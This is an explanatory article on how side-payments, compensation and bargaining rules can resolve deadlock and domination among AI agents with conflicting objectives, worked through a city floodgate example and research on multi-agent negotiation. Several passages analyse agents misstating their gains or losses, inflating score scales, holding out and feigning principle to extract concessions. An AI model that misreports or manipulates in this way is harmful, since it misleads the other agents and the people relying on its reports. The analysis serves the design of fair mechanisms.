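# Side-payments and compensation between AI agents with conflicting objectives

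## What side-payments are, and the two failures they address

A side-payment is something of value that one party gives another in return for taking an action or consenting to one. For example, a factory might pay its neighbours to put up with its smoke. The idea comes from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It is relevant to AI whenever software agents with different objectives must settle on a single course of action.

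An agent's objective is the quantity it tries to raise or lower, such as expected flood damage or average travel time. A joint action is a single choice that affects all the agents and that they must make together. A city, for example, cannot open a floodgate for one agent and keep it shut for another. The fallback, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, is the value each agent gets if they reach no agreement. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, call it the "conflict" or "status quo point".

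### Three agents and a floodgate

Suppose a city runs a flood agent, a traffic agent and a hospital agent. Before a storm, they can do nothing, close a floodgate (which blocks some roads), or clear the roads for traffic (which leaves the city more exposed to flooding). The table shows each agent's gain or loss compared with doing nothing, in credits the agents can pass to one another.

| Joint action | Flood agent | Traffic agent | Hospital agent | Total gain |
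|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep things as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close the gate | +7 | −3 | +1 | 5 |
| Clear the roads | −4 | +6 | 0 | 2 |

The numbers are illustrative. The situation is a simplified version of one in *Multi-Agent Goal Negotiation and the Economy of Meaning* (kanaria007, 2025), published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The last column adds one agent's gain to another's loss, which assumes transferable utility. This means the agents share a payment unit that each values at a constant rate, so the flood agent loses exactly as much by paying a credit as the traffic agent gains by receiving it. Without some such assumption, the sum would mix centimetres of water with minutes of delay. Closing the gate is then the efficient outcome under transferable utility, because it is the joint action with the largest total gain.

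### Deadlock and domination

Suppose the three agents must agree unanimously, and things stay as they are if they don't. The traffic agent vetoes closing the gate because it would lose 3, and the flood agent vetoes clearing the roads because it would lose 4. Nothing changes, and the agents miss out on 5 credits of possible gain. This is deadlock, where agents fail to agree even though some joint action combined with payments would leave every agent better off.

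Deadlock can also be stable. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose the flood and hospital agents vote to close the gate and the traffic agent votes against. If the traffic agent switched its vote, it would lose 3, and if either of the others switched, nothing would change. The failed vote is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and better reasoning by any single agent will not end the deadlock.

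Taking the veto away can lead to domination, where one agent's objective repeatedly determines the outcome and another agent bears uncompensated losses. If the flood agent always has priority, the gate closes before every storm. Over ten storms, the flood agent gains 70, the hospital agent gains 10 and the traffic agent loses 30. In this case, the dominant agent at least picks the efficient action. If the traffic agent had priority instead, the roads would be cleared every time, for a total gain of 2 per storm instead of the 5 available from closing the gate.

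Fixed weights do no better. If a coordinator multiplies the traffic agent's score by some weight *w* and then adds up the three scores, closing the gate scores 8 − 3*w* and clearing the roads scores 6*w* − 4. The coordinator therefore closes the gate in every storm if *w* is below 4/3, and clears the roads in every storm if *w* is above it. The weight determines which agent loses, but the loser gets nothing in return whatever the weight is.

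A side-payment can leave all three agents better off than the fallback. If the flood agent pays the traffic agent 4 credits to agree to closing the gate, the flood agent ends 3 ahead, the traffic agent ends 1 ahead, and the hospital agent still gains 1. Any payment above 3 and below 7 leaves all three better off.

Economists would call the deal a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Without payments, the table contains no such change, because every move from one row to another hurts somebody. All three rows are therefore "Pareto optimal", including the one in which nothing happens. Payments can turn some of these moves into Pareto improvements. Suppose the traffic agent pays the flood agent 5 credits to consent to clearing the roads, which gives gains of 1, 1 and 0. If the gate is closed instead and the flood agent pays the traffic agent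 5 credits, the gains are 2, 2 and 1, which every agent prefers. Once credits can move freely, only the action with the largest total gain remains Pareto optimal.

### Coase on bargaining over harm

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes the classic argument for settling such conflicts by payment. Coase argued that the harm is reciprocal, because stopping a factory to spare its neighbours harms the factory. The problem is therefore to decide which harm is more serious. He thought most economists of the time had misdescribed this problem when they held that a business that harms its neighbours should pay damages, pay a tax, or move.

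In his main example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a farmer's crops. The farmer's land yields a crop worth $12 at a cost of $10, a net gain of $2. The herd grows until it destroys $3 worth of crop a year, for which the cattle-raiser must pay. The cattle-raiser would now rather give the farmer any sum below $3 to leave the land idle, and the farmer would accept any sum above $2. They can therefore strike a bargain between $2 and $3, as the parties in the floodgate case can between 3 and 7 credits. In a closely related case, Coase says only that the size of the payment would depend on how shrewd the two were as bargainers.

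More surprisingly, the herd ends up the same size whether or not the law makes the cattle-raiser liable for crop damage. Suppose the third steer in the herd destroys $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means forgoing $3. Either way, the steer has to earn more than $3 on top of its other costs. Coase applied the same reasoning to an 1879 case in which a doctor won an injunction against a confectioner whose machinery shook his consulting room. After the ruling, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise. Had the confectioner won, the doctor could have paid him to stop. Whether the machinery ought to run depended on whether it added more to the confectioner's income than it took from the doctor's.

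Later writers turned this into the "Coase theorem". Ellickson, who studied how landowners in Shasta County, California, resolve disputes over trespassing livestock, gives its strongest form: when bargaining costs nothing, changing the liability rule has no effect on how people use resources.

The floodgate example shows both the strength of the argument and its limit. In place of a legal rule, it has a default that determines which agent gets its way if talks fail. Gains appear in the order flood, traffic, hospital.

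| Who decides if talks fail | Fallback | Flood agent pays traffic agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; things stay as they are | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3, 1, 1 |
| The traffic agent | −4, 6, 0 | 10 | −3, 7, 1 |
| The flood agent | 7, −3, 1 | nothing | 7, −3, 1 |

The gate closes in all three rows, as Coase's reasoning implies. The pattern would be the same if the payments of 4 and 10 were replaced by any others within their ranges. When the traffic agent decides, the flood agent must offer it more than 9 credits to make closing the gate worthwhile, and the flood agent ends up worse off than if nothing had changed before the storm. When the flood agent decides, the two make no bargain, because the traffic agent would pay at most 3 credits to keep the gate open and the flood agent would want more than 7.

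The bottom row shows domination again, and the outcome is efficient. Free bargaining determines which action the agents take, but it does not compensate the loser, and Coase himself set questions of equity aside. The possibility of paying is therefore enough to resolve deadlock, but it resolves domination only if the losing agent has something to sell, such as a veto, or if a rule requires the winner to compensate it.

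Coase thought bargaining was costly in practice. The parties must find each other, make their terms known, negotiate, draw up a contract and then check that everyone keeps to it. If these costs exceed the gain, no deal happens and the initial allocation of rights stands, whether good or bad. Programs can presumably exchange offers more easily than farmers can, but checking that the other side has kept its promises may be just as hard for them.

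### Negotiation among software agents

By the mid-1980s, some computer scientists were studying negotiation among programs that serve separate parties, each with its own goals. In *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed that agents vote rather than negotiate, with a system of charges that removes their incentive to misstate their preferences.

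Kraus (1993), in *Agents Contracting Tasks in Non-Collaborative Environments*, used payment more directly. She asked how one selfish agent could get another to do a job for it, and saw two ways, threats and rewards, of which her paper deals with rewards. One kind of reward is barter, help now for help later. Kraus thought it a poor basis for cooperation because the agent that needs help today may be unable to return it, and the agent able to help may never need anything back. The other kind is money. In one of her examples, an American robot on Mars wants a German robot to dig for it but cannot watch it work, so it offers a sum payable only if the digging yields an agreed output. Kraus also noted that because the reward comes after the work, the payer must be made to pay, either by concern for its reputation, if the two will meet again, or by outside enforcement.

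Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, use a lottery instead of payment. They assume that agents can compare their gains in common units but have no money with which to compensate one another. Suppose two agents can reach a state that satisfies both by a plan whose two roles cost 6 and 3, or reach another such state by a plan whose roles cost 5 each. The first plan has a lower total cost but divides it unequally. The agents can agree to that plan and draw lots for the roles, and with even odds each expects to bear a cost of 4.5. The method also assumes that either agent can perform either role at the same cost.

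A flood agent and a traffic agent cannot swap roles, but they could break the deadlock by drawing lots between the two actions. With even odds, the flood agent expects to gain 1.5, the traffic agent 1.5 and the hospital agent 0.5. The expected total is only 3.5 because the lottery picks the worse action half the time. The probability of closing the gate can rise to two-thirds before the traffic agent expects a loss, which brings the expected total to 4. A side-payment achieves the full 5 because the agents can take the better action every time and compensate the traffic agent separately for its loss.

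### The goal trade proposal

Thirty years later, kanaria007 starts from the same two failures. If each agent pursues only its own score, either "everyone vetoes everyone" or one agent dominates. The proposed remedy is a structured record called a "goal trade proposal", in which each agent states its terms for one joint action.

In the worked case, a city considers partly closing a gate and sending traffic through two other sectors. Each agent scores the action against a baseline. The flood agent gives it +0.70 for flood risk and +0.20 for damage, the traffic agent −0.30 for delay and −0.05 for fairness, and the health agent +0.10 for hospital access and +0.05 for emergency response. A coordinator that always puts flood risk first would accept the plan every time. As kanaria007 points out, this hides the recurring burden on traffic.

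The proposal makes that loss explicit. The flood agent accepts the action if its flood-risk score rises by at least 0.60, and it offers the traffic agent support during flood recovery. The traffic agent accepts a loss on delay of up to 0.35, but requires the recovery support with a probability of at least 0.95, under a commitment that expires at the end of the month. The health agent requires only that hospital access not get worse. Software then checks that the plan breaches no safety or ethics limit (agents may not trade these away), logs the deal as a contract, and records the flood agent's obligation in a ledger of what agents owe each other.

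This is an independent design sketch. kanaria007 labels it a draft, reports no trial of it, and claims no strong game-theoretic guarantees. Open questions include whether its rules have acceptable Nash equilibria, whether they find all the mutually beneficial trades, and how easily an agent could profit from false scores. Finding the best set of actions and trades under many constraints can also take exponential time in the worst case.

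The sketch is also less like a side-payment than it first appears. The flood agent offers a future favour in return, which is the barter that Kraus warned against. The sample proposal gives no amount for the recovery support, so readers can't tell whether it is worth more or less than a 0.30 loss on delay. The traffic agent's loss on fairness is small, but the proposal neither limits it nor compensates for it.

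### What a working settlement needs

The deal at 4 credits looked easy because the example made several assumptions, including that a credit is worth roughly the same to every agent. If a credit were worth only a third as much to the traffic agent as to the flood agent, the traffic agent would want more than 9 credits to cover its loss of 3. The flood agent would not pay more than 7, so the deadlock would return.

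The agents also need a way to divide the gain. Every payment between 3 and 7 leaves all three better off than the fallback, so two agents might haggle over the amount until the storm arrives. Bargaining theory offers several rules for dividing the gain, but they give different results.

Another problem is that each agent reports its own figures in the table and has a reason to misstate them. The traffic agent has a reason to report a loss of 6 when its loss is 3, and the flood agent has a reason to understate its gain. If the traffic agent claims a loss of 6 and the flood agent claims a gain of only 5, a deal that would have suited both falls through.

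Finally, promises to pay must be binding. Once the gate is shut, the flood agent has nothing to gain by paying, and a traffic agent that foresees this will not give up its veto. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents keep their public commitments, under monitoring and enforcement if necessary. The problem is harder when the payment is a debt due much later. Binding promises can also cause harm, because an agent may use them to influence the choice in its own favour. One proposed remedy is to cap how much any agent may promise.

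## How compensation removes a veto, and when deadlock remains

We assume for now that agents know each other's gains and losses and keep their promises. Compensation can then overcome a veto if the gains and losses add up to a positive total, because some set of payments will leave every agent better off than before. No set of payments can do this if the total is zero or negative.

### The test and its proof

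In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2005) prove this for software agents that exchange indivisible items. Each agent puts a value on every bundle of items it might hold. A deal changes the allocation of items and may come with payments, which must sum to zero because whatever one agent pays, another receives.

Let *gᵢ* be agent *i*'s gain from the deal, negative if the agent loses, and let *pᵢ* be its net payment, negative if the agent receives money. The agent ends up better off when *gᵢ* is greater than *pᵢ*. If that holds for every agent, the total gain *G* must be positive, because the net payments add up to zero.

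To prove the converse, we need payments that work whenever *G* is positive. With *n* agents, let each one pay *pᵢ* = *gᵢ* − *G*/*n*. These payments sum to *G* − *G* = 0, and each agent keeps *G*/*n*, which is positive.

The proof doesn't require items to change hands, so it also covers a joint action such as closing the floodgate, which is worth +7 to the flood agent, −3 to the traffic agent and +1 to the hospital agent, for a total of 5. Under the payments in the proof, the flood agent pays about 4.67 credits to the traffic agent and 0.67 to the hospital agent, and each agent ends 5/3 ahead. The proof uses an equal split only because it is a convenient way to show that suitable payments exist. Many other payments would also work, because the traffic agent needs more than 3 credits and the other two can pay up to 8 between them.

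The hospital agent's one credit would matter more if the flood agent gained only 2.5 from closing the gate. Neither could then cover the traffic agent's loss alone, but together they could pay up to 3.5 credits. If the flood agent paid 2.3 and the hospital agent 0.8, all three would gain slightly.

The test also shows when a veto should stand. If closing the gate cost the traffic agent 9 credits, the total would be −1, so the other two agents would not be willing to pay enough to get its consent.

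### Why a series of deals ends at the efficient outcome

If the agents keep making deals, in any order, and each deal comes with payments that benefit everyone involved, they will end at an efficient allocation. Every such deal raises the total, so the agents can never return to an earlier allocation, and since there are only finitely many allocations, the deals must end. They cannot end at an allocation with less than the largest possible total, because moving straight from there to the best allocation would raise the total, and by the lemma some set of payments would make that move acceptable to everyone. Sandholm first proved this result for agents that reallocate tasks.

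The theorem may look trivial, since it allows a single deal to move any number of items among any number of agents. Endriss and colleagues reply that it matters because it holds for any sequence of deals. No early deal can trap the agents in a poor outcome. Suppose the agents have agreed to clear the roads. Until the storm arrives, they can switch to closing the gate. The flood agent would gain 11, the hospital agent would gain 1 and the traffic agent would lose 9. The total rises by 3, so suitable payments exist for the switch as well. If the agents run out of time halfway, the deals they have made still leave the total higher than at the start.

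The theorem assumes that a deal goes ahead whenever suitable payments exist, and does not address how the agents find the deal or agree on the payments. Finding the best allocation is as hard as picking the winning bids in an auction where bidders bid on bundles, and no known method solves that problem quickly in every large case.

The agents also need enough money. An agent may have to pay out almost all of its gain, and Endriss and colleagues doubt that this is realistic when agents negotiate over scarce resources. Virtual credits do not solve this, because the agents must hand over something of real value after the negotiation. If the flood agent had only 2 credits to spend, and the hospital agent would pay no more than 1, the veto would stand despite a total gain of 5.

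### When deals are too small

The theorem also requires that agents can make deals of any size and complexity. Suppose one agent holds two items that it values at 7 together but at 2 and 3 separately. A second agent values the pair at 8 and either item alone at 3. By selling one item, the first agent would lose 4 or 5 in value while the second would gain only 3, so no price suits both. If they can trade only one item at a time, the total value therefore stays at 7, even though selling the pair for 7.5 would leave each agent 0.5 better off.

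Deals between two agents can get stuck in the same way. Suppose agents A, B and C each hold one item. A wants B's item, B wants C's and C wants A's. Each agent values the item it wants at 2. B and C also value their own items at 2, A values its own at 1, and any other holding is worth nothing. These values follow a general construction in Endriss and colleagues.

| Change | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
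| None | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A and B swap | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A and C swap | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B and C swap | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| All three exchange at once | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Every swap between two agents lowers the total, and giving an item away for money alone would lower it further. By the lemma, no payments can make any of these steps acceptable to everyone, so the total stays at 5. The three-way exchange raises the total to 6, and with a small payment from A to the other two, all three are better off.

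Endriss and colleagues prove that any deal that can't be split into separate deals among separate groups of agents is, for some values and some starting allocation, the only way to reach the efficient outcome. A protocol that restricts the form of deals will therefore sometimes leave agents stuck, however much time and computing power they have. Such restrictions are common. For example, the contract net, a classic protocol for software agents, typically passes on one item or task at a time.

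Simple deals are enough to reach the maximum total value when values are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts to each agent. If the total is below its maximum, some agent must hold an item that another agent values more, and selling the item to that agent raises the total. Chevaleyre and colleagues showed that this guarantee fails for any broader class of values, except one that also lets an agent put a value on holding nothing.

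### What agents can reach without payments

Without payments, even a deal over one item can fail. If the holder values an item at 4 and another agent values it at 7, handing it over raises their combined value by 3, but the holder has no reason to agree. If the other agent pays 5.5 for it, each gains 1.5.

Agents that cannot pay one another can still make Pareto improvements, which harm nobody. Endriss and colleagues show that a series of these always ends at a Pareto optimal allocation. This guarantee is much weaker than the one that holds with payments, because the starting point may already be Pareto optimal, as in the floodgate example.

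Zlotkin and Rosenschein also treat Pareto optimality as the main test of efficiency for self-interested agents, because such agents would not generally accept a loss just to raise the system's total.

Payments are unnecessary when values are additive and each item is worth 1 to agents that need it and 0 to those that do not. Agents can then reach the largest total value by giving items they do not need to agents that do. This requires some goodwill, since the giver gets nothing in return.

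### Holding out

Suitable payments exist by the lemma, but the agents still have to agree on one set of them. An agent with a veto may hold out, turning down a payment that more than covers its loss in the hope of a larger one. This can block a deal even when every agent knows all the figures.

Suppose two road agents, one for the north and one for the south, replace the traffic agent, and the hospital agent is not involved. Each road agent has a veto and loses 1.5 credits if the gate closes. They name their prices at the same time, and the flood agent, which gains 7 if the gate closes, accepts if the prices total 7 or less. If each asks for 3.5, the gate closes. If each asks for 6, it stays open, and neither road agent can change that alone without cutting its price to 1, which is less than its loss. This failure is a Nash equilibrium, even though closing the gate would leave the three agents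 4 credits better off in total.

Approaching the road agents one at a time does not solve the problem. If the northern agent signs for 2 credits, payable once the gate closes, the southern agent can ask for almost 5. Each would rather sign last. (An agent can also hold out by threatening to do something harmful, which is a separate problem from refusing consent.)

In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller (1998) used a problem of this kind to explain why many Moscow storefronts stood empty while street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several parties, each of which could refuse. Heller calls such a resource an anticommons. People tend to underuse it, whereas they tend to overuse a commons, which many people may use and nobody may close to others.

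Buchanan and Yoon (2000) modeled the idea in *Symmetric Tragedies*. In their example, drivers who want to park on a vacant lot beside a village need a green ticket from one seller and a red ticket from another. Each seller sets a price without consulting the other.

The model works for any number of owners. Let use of the lot be 1 − *p*, where *p* is the sum of all the fees and 1 is the level of use when parking is free. An owner who charges *f* while the others charge *s* in total earns *f*(1 − *f* − *s*), which is highest when *f* = 1 − *f* − *s*. The right-hand side is the level of use, so in equilibrium every owner's fee equals the level of use, *q*. With *n* owners, the total price is *nq*, so *q* = 1 − *nq*, which gives *q* = 1/(*n* + 1).

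| Owners | Fee per owner | Total price | Use | Owners' joint income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 9/100 |

Use is 0.25 with three owners, compared with 0.5 under a single owner. The three also earn less in total than the single owner would, because each ignores how its fee affects the others' income. If one owner cut its fee from 0.25 to 0.20, use would rise from 0.25 to 0.30. That owner's income would fall by 0.0025, but each of the other two would earn 0.0125 more. They would be willing to pay for the cut, but the model doesn't allow such payments. Schulz, Parisi and Depoorter, using a more general model in *Fragmentation in Property*, also find that underuse grows steadily as ownership becomes more divided.

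In the parking example, the single owner's choice is efficient because each extra car makes the lot less valuable to the others. For something that doesn't get crowded, such as software, free use would be best. A single owner would already keep out half the users, and three owners would keep out even more.

The anticommons is consistent with the lemma. Buchanan and Yoon note that the kind of contracts Coase described could restore the efficient result, but they simply assume that such contracts are impracticable. If the three owners sold one joint ticket for 1/2 and shared the income, each would get 1/12 instead of 1/16. The obstacle is that each owner sets its price separately. If several AI agents each control a necessary permission, negotiating a single price for the whole set would keep separate fees from piling up, although the agents would still have to agree on how to share the income.

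Compensation cannot remove every veto. Buchanan and Yoon point out that a permit office may be unable to keep the money it collects or may not care about it, and that a "genuine zealot" may ignore any compensation. The same would be true of an AI agent whose objective treats some harm as infinitely bad or gives no value to the credits the others use. The total gain then cannot be measured in those credits, and the lemma does not apply.

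### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents can also fail to agree because each insists on a different idea of a fair outcome. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this in small learning systems in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They had in mind two companies that train agents separately and then let them negotiate with each other.

In a simple version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players each choose a concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to pick one concert for both players gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the average payoffs, a standard that Nash proposed. Each of the three solutions can be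 defended on principle, so two well-meaning designers could build agents that never choose the same concert.

The researchers compared this game with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to exploit the other but both can recognise the same cooperative outcome. They also used two games in which agents collect coins on a grid. In the one they designed, both agents can step onto a shared coin together, which gives the largest total payoff but favours one of them. An agent that cares about inequality would sometimes let the disadvantaged agent take a coin of its own.

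They trained the agents with two methods. In the first, called LOLA, each agent considers how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. The second, a form of tit-for-tat, trains an agent to cooperate according to a chosen standard of fairness and to punish a partner that departs from it. The researchers then formed some pairs from agents that had learned together and others from agents that had learned separately.

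In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game, agents that had learned separately usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when they didn't. LOLA agents had no explicit standard, but in the concert game different training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs also did much worse together. In the new coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's different standard for cheating and punished it.

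As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. An agent that notices its partner following a different standard picks again from its own set, and it punishes only real cheating. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

The table gives results for the new coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible by one of the two standards used.

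| First agent's standard | Second agent: largest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The harm from a clash of standards depends heavily on which agent holds which standard. The score was 0.12 in one arrangement, but 0.92 in the reverse, where the clash did very little harm. In the low-scoring arrangement, making the first agent flexible raised the score to 0.91, and making only the second flexible raised it to 0.69.

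However, an agent willing to follow either standard ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. In the concert game, a stubborn first player gets 4 from a flexible partner, and a stubborn second player gets 2 instead of the 1 it might have had. Each designer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, but if both do, both agents get nothing. Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on how much better design can help. If each standard is an equilibrium, an agent that sticks to its own standard against a partner that sticks to another can do no better than if it had given way. To do better against a range of partners, an agent would have to depart from equilibrium play, which would leave it open to exploitation.

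These were small simulations from 2021, in which the agents knew each other's payoffs and the researchers wrote the standards by hand. The agents also could not pay each other, which matters in the concert game. If both players choose Bach and the first pays the second between 1 and 2, both do better than if they had both chosen Stravinsky. With a payment of 1.5, each ends with 2.5.

Payments would therefore settle which concert to attend, but the players could still disagree about the amount. In the floodgate case, one designer might build a traffic agent that insists on at least an equal share of the gain, which requires a payment of about 4.67. Another might build a flood agent that pays only for proven losses plus a tenth, or 3.3. Both positions are defensible, but the flood agent offers less than the traffic agent will accept, so the gate stays open.

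One way to avoid deadlock is for the agents to adopt a common rule in advance for choosing a plan. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) considers two agents that would both save by coordinating their routes but prefer different joint plans. It treats the choice as a bargaining problem and compares four rules, including choosing the plan with the largest total savings and choosing the one that is best for the worse-off agent. This works only if both agents accept the same rule.

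Language models show a pattern similar to the one from 2021. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, but "the picture reverses" in Bach or Stravinsky. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargain over road space for two groups of traffic. Agents with fairness-oriented objectives seemed to agree more easily but left some of the road unallocated, while aggressive agents could use the space well when they agreed. The effect of giving only one side a fairness-oriented objective also depended on which side it was, much as in the 2021 coin game.

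*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that language-model agents make commitments to each other based on shared values, since agents that reason only from individual preferences are likely to miss mutually beneficial deals. The proposal faces the same trade-off between flexibility and exploitation, because an agent could falsely claim to be acting on principle to win concessions. The paper leaves open how to prevent this.

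## Dividing the gain so that no agent's scale or weight decides

The simplest common rule for choosing a joint action is to pick the one with the highest sum of the agents' scores. This works only if every agent scores in the same unit. Suppose the traffic agent in the floodgate example multiplies its scores by 10 and the other two agents leave theirs unchanged.

| Joint action | Flood agent | Traffic agent (×10) | Hospital agent | Sum |
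|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep things as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close the gate | +7 | −30 | +1 | −22 |
| Clear the roads | −4 | +60 | 0 | +56 |

The coordinator now clears the roads, although clearing them has a true total of 2 and closing the gate has a true total of 5. The effect is the same as giving the traffic agent a fixed weight of 10, and any weight above 4/3 reverses the choice. The flood agent could respond by multiplying its own scores, and the choice would then depend on which agent exaggerated more. The same problem can arise without cheating, because a programmer who starts recording delays in seconds instead of minutes multiplies the traffic agent's scores by 60.

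Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect deliberately. They simulated a rabbit that had to find food on a grid without meeting a wolf. One program, or module, learned from rewards for finding food and another from rewards for avoiding the wolf. At each step the rabbit took the action with the highest sum of the two modules' estimates of future reward. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, the rabbit's performance settled at a lower level.

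They then gave the choice to an arbitrator, a third learning program that decided which module controlled the next step. The arbitrator received its own reward of 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for surviving a step without eating. Because it ignored the size of the modules' estimates, multiplying the wolf module's rewards did no harm. The comparison somewhat favors the arbitrator, since the researchers measured both systems by its reward formula.

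Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) used a similar arbitrator in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in each situation and adds up the weighted estimates, so it can find compromise actions that a system can miss when it hands control to one module at a time.

Both designs need an overall reward that fixes how much food is worth compared with safety. A programmer building a single rabbit can write that reward. When the agents serve different owners, whoever writes it decides whose objective wins, so the owners would argue about the overall reward instead.

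### Why utilities have no common unit

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. If a function *U* describes an agent's preferences, then *aU* + *b* describes them equally well for any positive *a* and any *b*, because both imply the same choices, even between gambles. The traffic agent's choices therefore can't show whether its loss is 3 or 30.

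Under Harsanyi's theorem on combining utilities, a system acting for two parties should maximise a weighted sum, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂. Each weight both converts one party's units into the other's and sets how much that party counts. If the traffic agent multiplies its utility by 10, dividing its weight by 10 restores the original choice, but the formula doesn't determine which weights are right. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes how the parties could bargain over the weights.

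Simpkins and Isbell trace the difficulty to an impossibility result that Bhat, Isbell and Mateas published in 2006, which builds on Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose several modules must settle on one of three or more actions. A good method would work for any set of modules, pick an action if every module prefers it, and choose between two actions in the same way whether or not a third is available. Rescaling one module's values would not change the result, and no module would always get its way. No method has all five properties. Adding up scores makes the result depend on each module's scale, and the rabbit's arbitrator, if it counts as a module, always gets its way.

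A rule that is unaffected by rescaling also has a drawback, because a larger number may reflect a greater need. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives the example of two electric cars that share one unit of charging capacity. Many divisions are stable, meaning that neither car could lower its cost by changing only its own charging. These range from 0.182 for the first car and 0.818 for the second to the reverse. The conventional choice is the division at which both cars face the same price for capacity, which gives identical cars half each. Multiplying the first car's costs by 3 moves this division to about 0.659 for the first car and 0.341 for the second, although the range of stable divisions stays the same.

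The shift makes sense if the factor of 3 reflects a more urgent journey, but if the report was inflated, the first car has gained capacity without having a more urgent journey. A rule based only on reports cannot respond to urgency without also responding to inflation.

### Two rules that ignore scale

The Nash bargaining solution multiplies the agents' gains instead of adding them. Let *uᵢ* be agent *i*'s utility from an outcome and *dᵢ* its utility from the fallback. Among outcomes that leave nobody below the fallback, the solution picks the one with the largest value of

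(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*uₙ* − *dₙ*).

If the traffic agent multiplies its utility by 10, every product becomes 10 times larger, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Adding a constant changes nothing either, because it cancels in the subtraction. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists four conditions and only this solution meets all four. It is Pareto optimal, it treats agents in identical positions alike, it does not change if the agents lose options they would not have chosen, and it does not depend on the scale or zero point of any agent's utility.

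The Nash solution avoids the impossibility result by giving the fallback, doing nothing, a special role. It can rank closing the gate above or below clearing the roads, depending on what each agent would get from this third option.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution looks at how far each agent gets towards its best possible result. Let *mᵢ* be the most agent *i* could get without pushing anyone else below the fallback. The solution makes the smallest of the fractions

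(*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*) / (*mᵢ* − *dᵢ*)

as large as possible. With two agents this normally makes the fractions equal. Rescaling an agent's utility multiplies the top and bottom of its fraction by the same number, so it has no effect.

Without payments, both rules give a lottery in the floodgate example. The agents close the gate with probability *p* and otherwise clear the roads. The expected gains are 11*p* − 4 for the flood agent, 6 − 9*p* for the traffic agent and *p* for the hospital agent. Within the range that leaves every agent above the fallback, the product of these gains is highest at *p* ≈ 0.54, a solution of 99*p*² − 68*p* + 8 = 0. The expected gains are then roughly 1.9, 1.2 and 0.5, for a total of 3.6.

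The flood agent can expect at most 3.33, when *p* is 2/3, and the traffic agent at most 2.73, when *p* is 4/11. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets *p* at about 0.52, where each agent gets half of its maximum. The table compares these rules with two others.

| Rule | Probability of closing the gate | Same, after the traffic agent multiplies its scores by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1 | 0 |
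| Best for the worst-off agent | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Nash | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Exaggeration hurts the traffic agent under the rule that favours the worst-off agent. The inflated scores make it appear well off, so its true expected gain falls from 0.6 to 0.07. It would do better to report smaller numbers, so this rule also depends on scale.

### How payments measure intensity

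The lottery wastes 1.4 of the 5 credits available, and payments recover them. If the agents close the gate and have enough credits, they can divide the total gain of 5 however they like. The Nash product is then highest when all three gains are equal, because moving a little from a larger gain to a smaller one raises the product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same answer, since it gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, which is 5 for all three. Each agent gains 1.67 credits, so the flood agent makes the same payments as in the compensation proof, 4.67 to the traffic agent and 0.67 to the hospital agent.

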